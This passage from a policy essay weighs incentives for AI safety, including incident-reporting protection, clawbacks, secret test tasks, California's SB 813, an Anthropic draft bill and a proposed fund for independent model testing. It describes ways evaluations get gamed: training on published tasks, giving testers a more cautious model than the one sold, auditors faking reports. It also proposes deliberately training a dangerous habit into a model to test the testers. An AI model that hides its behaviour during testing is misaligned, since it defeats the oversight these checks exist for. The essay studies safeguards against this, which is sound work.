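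NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports in a typical year and uses them to warn about hazards. Nobody can say how many accidents this has prevented. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but aircraft, training and air traffic control also improved, and there is no comparison group without the system. There is better evidence that protecting people who report increases reporting. When Denmark gave its air traffic controllers confidentiality and protection from punishment in 2001, reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. Denmark also made it an offense not to report, so the increase wasn't due to protection alone.

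An AI regulator could adopt similar terms. It might waive fines for an unintentional incident if the developer reported it within 10 days and warned everyone affected. The developer would still have to fix the problem and pay for the damage. Anthropic's July disclosure would be a difficult case under such a rule. The company reported the break-ins soon after finding them, but the earliest had happened in April, so a regulator would have to decide whether the company should have noticed sooner.

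Such protection will let some careless companies escape a fine they deserve. Confidentiality would also work less well than in aviation, where an anonymous report could have come from any of hundreds of thousands of pilots. There are only a few frontier developers, so outsiders could easily guess which one had lost control of a model.

### Paying later and taking money back

An annual bonus is paid before many hazards are discovered. If a hidden flaw has a 20% chance of being discovered each year, waiting five years to pay instead of one raises the chance of finding it before payment from 20% to 67%. A clawback, the right to recover money already paid, has a similar effect. The TVA recovered twice what the Shaw Group had gained, but only after a six-year investigation.

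Since late 2023, US stock exchanges have required listed companies to recover executive bonuses that were based on accounts later found to be wrong. The rule covers only financial figures, so a company can let its executives keep a bonus based on a false injury rate. Such clawbacks may also lead managers to game their targets in other ways. In 2015, Lilian Chan and three other accounting researchers found that managers at companies that voluntarily adopted clawbacks manipulated their accounts less, but more often reached profit targets by other means, such as cutting research spending.

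Delaying bonuses also gives people longer to hide problems. An engineer who could lose five years of bonuses has a strong reason not to mention a flaw she discovers in the fourth year. A company can reduce this danger by letting people keep the money if they report their own mistakes before anyone else finds them. Employees will also want more money if they have to wait for it, particularly if they expect to leave.

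### Secret tests, caps and recognition

A tester should announce what it will measure but keep the actual tasks secret. It can publish some tasks for practice and base the reward on the rest. If a model does much better on the published tasks than on the secret ones, its developer has probably trained it on the published ones. Secret tasks don't stay secret for long, though, because a tester who sends them to a model on the developer's computers also reveals them to the developer. The tester therefore needs either the developer's agreement not to keep the tasks or a steady supply of new ones. Developers will also complain, with some justification, that they can't check a grade based on tasks they haven't seen.

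Subsidies for safety work should cover less than its full cost. If a government refunds 80% of what a company spends on safety testing, the company loses 20 cents on every dollar of testing it doesn't need. It then has no reason to invent hazards or tests for the money, unless it can inflate its bills. By contrast, the refrigerant factories could earn over €100 for every euro they spent burning waste gas. However, a company will also skip useful testing that it values at less than its 20% share of the cost.

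Where people already act out of conscience, an employer should either pay well or pay nothing and thank them properly. When Asulin and colleagues repeated the charity experiment, recognition raised more than a small payment did. If an engineer at an AI company reports a hazard, telling them what the company fixed as a result would be more useful than giving them a $50 voucher. Recognition costs little, but it won't persuade anyone to risk their job, so it can't replace protection or a large award for whistleblowers.

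### Legal protection for certified developers

Under the March 2025 draft of California's SB 813, certification would have protected developers, and companies using their AI, from injury and property claims unless they had acted intentionally. Fathom, which sponsored the bill and hoped to become a certifier, argued that private experts could keep safety standards up to date while the law gave businesses a reason to follow them. A group of academics also supported the bill because they thought government agencies would struggle to keep up with AI.

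The California Senate Judiciary Committee saw several ways that shielding certified AI from liability could backfire. Developers would have little reason to do more than the certificate required. Companies using certified AI would have a reason not to look for dangers, since knowing about one might make any harm it caused seem intentional. In the committee's example, a company notices serious problems with a certified self-driving system but uses it anyway, and the family of a pedestrian it kills can't recover damages. Certifiers competing for customers could also lower their standards.

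Legislators weakened the protection in stages (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). They first replaced the near-immunity with a presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could try to disprove, and later dropped the presumption. Under the law Governor Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, an audit that follows recognized standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit.

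The final version is much safer than the original because a developer that ignores a danger can still lose in court, but it also offers developers less. TechNet, a trade group, had already complained in January that the bill "lacks clear incentives", according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). Taking part is voluntary, and courts could probably have considered an audit even without the law. The weaker incentive is worth accepting to avoid a backfire, but few developers may take part.

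The law does less about who picks the auditor. Developers may choose and pay their verifiers as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The state has until January 1, 2028 to write the criteria for verifiers and could use that time to require spot-checks. The companion law, AB 1405, requires a registry of AI auditors by 2029 and bars unregistered people from performing certain audits after that, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both laws, while a software trade association objected that California was setting its own standards before national and international ones were ready.

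### Insurance discounts and executive pay

Insurers could charge less for AI systems that pass safety tests. The startup AIUC has taken a similar approach since 2025, auditing companies' AI agents against its own standard and selling insurance against the agents' mistakes. Supporters point out that an insurer loses money if it wrongly calls a system safe, while an auditor usually keeps its fee. American car insurers fund crash tests for a similar reason.

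The AI insurance market is still young, and some large insurers have tried to leave AI out of their ordinary policies. Insurance also suits everyday accidents better than catastrophes. An insurer that caps a policy at $50 million loses the same amount whether a disaster costs $50 million or $50 billion. And if the discount depends on few claims, customers may hide minor incidents, as farmers may have done.

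Most of these discounts would go to businesses that use AI, while the AI's developer would get nothing. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how legal minimums that focus on those businesses can lower safety. A discount so large that no business can afford to lose it would work similarly. In the paper's model, a developer makes an AI system safe up to some level, and a business that adapts the system can then make it safer. They share the revenue, which rises with the final level of safety.

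Suppose, using invented numbers, that the developer and the business each earn 1 unit of revenue for every unit of safety in the finished product, and that adding x units of safety costs whoever does it x²/2. Without any rule, each adds 1 unit, so the product has a safety of 2 and the developer makes a profit of 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. Now a rule requires the business to sell only products with a safety of at least 1.8, which the product already exceeds. If the developer then does no safety work, the business must add all 1.8 units itself, and it does so because it still makes a small profit. The developer's profit rises to 1.8 because it spends nothing, while safety falls from 2 to 1.8. Laufer and colleagues found that setting suitable minimums for both companies avoids this. An insurer could likewise offer the discount only if the developer's model had passed its own test.

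Tying executives' pay to safety is attractive because they control budgets and launch dates. Microsoft has made part of its top executives' bonuses depend on cybersecurity since its 2025 financial year, after hackers broke into US officials' email accounts that it hosted. This covers ordinary security more than the dangers of AI itself, but an AI company could use the same method. The effect depends on what the board counts. A bonus for a year without incidents would be a rate-based program for the people best placed to hide them. Transocean's executives earned most of their safety bonus in the year of the Deepwater Horizon explosion. It would be better to pay bonuses several years later, for results that an outside team has checked, and not to count incidents against executives who reported them.

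### Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Under the bill, outside evaluators would regularly assess frontier developers and their models. The evaluators would have to register with the Commerce Department but wouldn't need a license, and they would have to report an imminent catastrophic danger within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

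Anthropic called these "sensible policies". In the bill's favor, it would make outside evaluation compulsory nationwide, and evaluators can start work sooner if they don't have to wait for a license. Critics were more concerned that, after an evaluation, the government could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that this limit could make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is today. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic promised to revise the draft after safety advocates criticized it, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

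Gujarat's experience suggests that licensing matters less than who chooses and pays the evaluator. Its auditors were officially certified, yet 29% of their audits falsely reported compliance. Banning payments that depend on the result is sensible, but an evaluator that earns $200,000 a year from a developer still has a reason to please it. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the policy framework Anthropic published in June suggested exploring licenses for evaluators, and government or pooled funding to keep them financially independent of any one developer. Restoring the pooled funding would probably improve the draft more than adding a license.

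### A payment for outside testing

Suppose a government offers AI developers $1 million for each new model that an outside organization tests before release. The developer hires the tester and submits the report. If proper testing costs $400,000, the offer looks generous.

A self-interested developer given $1 million to have each new model tested would hire a lenient tester for $50,000 and keep the other $950,000. It would also call every minor update a new model to collect the money again. The government should therefore set up a fund that assigns testers at random and pays them $600,000 directly. The fund would reimburse the developer for only 80% of what it spends on helping the testers, up to $300,000 a model and for at most two models a year. It wouldn't pay for audits that the law already requires.

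The developer can no longer profit from the program, but now it may not join. If it thinks there is a 10% chance that the tests will uncover a problem and cause a launch delay costing $50 million, joining costs it $5 million on average. Developers that expect bad results would stay away, and paying everyone enough to attract them would be very expensive. The government could make testing compulsory, as with pollution audits in Gujarat. If it lacks the votes for that, it could publish the names of developers that refuse. Some will have good reasons for refusing, so it should publish their reasons too.

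A developer that joins could give the testers a more cautious version of its model than it later sells. To prevent this, the fund holds back half of the developer's money for a year. Meanwhile, testers use ordinary customer accounts to run secret tasks on the public version. The developer loses that half if the two versions behave very differently and it can't explain why. The developer gets the same amount whether or not the tests find a danger, partly because a large subsidy for public warnings could make its rivals hurry.

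The auditor has a different opportunity. It earns $200,000 by doing the work properly, but $600,000 by writing a vague and reassuring report without testing anything. The fund therefore has a second team repeat some of the tests. An auditor caught doing no work loses its fee and a bond it posted in advance, like the deposits some bug bounties require. If the second team always recognizes a worthless report, cheating stops paying when

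chance of a repeat test × ($600,000 + bond) > $400,000

| Share of tests repeated | Bond must exceed | Average cost of repeat tests per model |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $1,400,000 | $80,000 |
| 40% | $400,000 | $160,000 |
| 50% | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| 67% | $0 | $267,000 |

Repeating only 20% of tests, as in Gujarat, would require a bond of $1.4 million. Few university groups could post that much, so the fund would be left with a few large firms. A reasonable compromise would be to repeat 40% of tests and ask for a bond of $500,000.

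An auditor could also protect its bond by reporting everything as dangerous. False alarms found in the repeat tests should therefore also count against it, and each finding should include instructions that another team can follow. Some auditors will go easy on a developer in the hope of consulting work later, so they should agree not to take the developer's money for two years. That rule will be costly, because many people who are good at testing AI earn their living from AI companies.

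The program also needs researchers to write secret tasks and run the repeat tests. If it pays them $20,000 for each set of tasks, a researcher can split one good idea into ten sets, or relabel general ability questions as safety tests. A yearly grant removes the reason to split ideas, and other researchers can choose which tasks the fund will use. Someone could still sell the tasks to a developer, so the fund mixes tasks by several researchers in every test and investigates if a model does unusually well on one person's tasks.

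Researchers who are paid to repeat tests could skip the work and report the same result as the first team. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical solution by the economist David Rahman, in which the person paying sometimes alters what is being inspected and checks whether the inspector reports the change. The fund could take a freely available model, train a dangerous habit into it, and send it out for testing like any other. Anyone who reported nothing wrong would have to explain why they missed it. The same method works on auditors, but the planted fault has to resemble a real one, or testers will learn to look only for planted faults.

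With these changes, the program costs up to $1.06 million per model, plus the researchers' grants and the planted tests. That is slightly more than the original offer, which could have bought $50,000 worth of lenient testing.

Government funding for outside tests could still backfire if developers relied on those tests and cut back their own. To check for this, the government could start with smaller developers and fund tests for a random half of their new models. Six months after each model's release, funded or not, it would check the model's behavior through an ordinary customer account. If the funded models behaved worse than the others, it should stop the payments. A trial of 40 models could detect only a large difference, so it would have to run for several years before anyone could be confident that the program was doing no harm.
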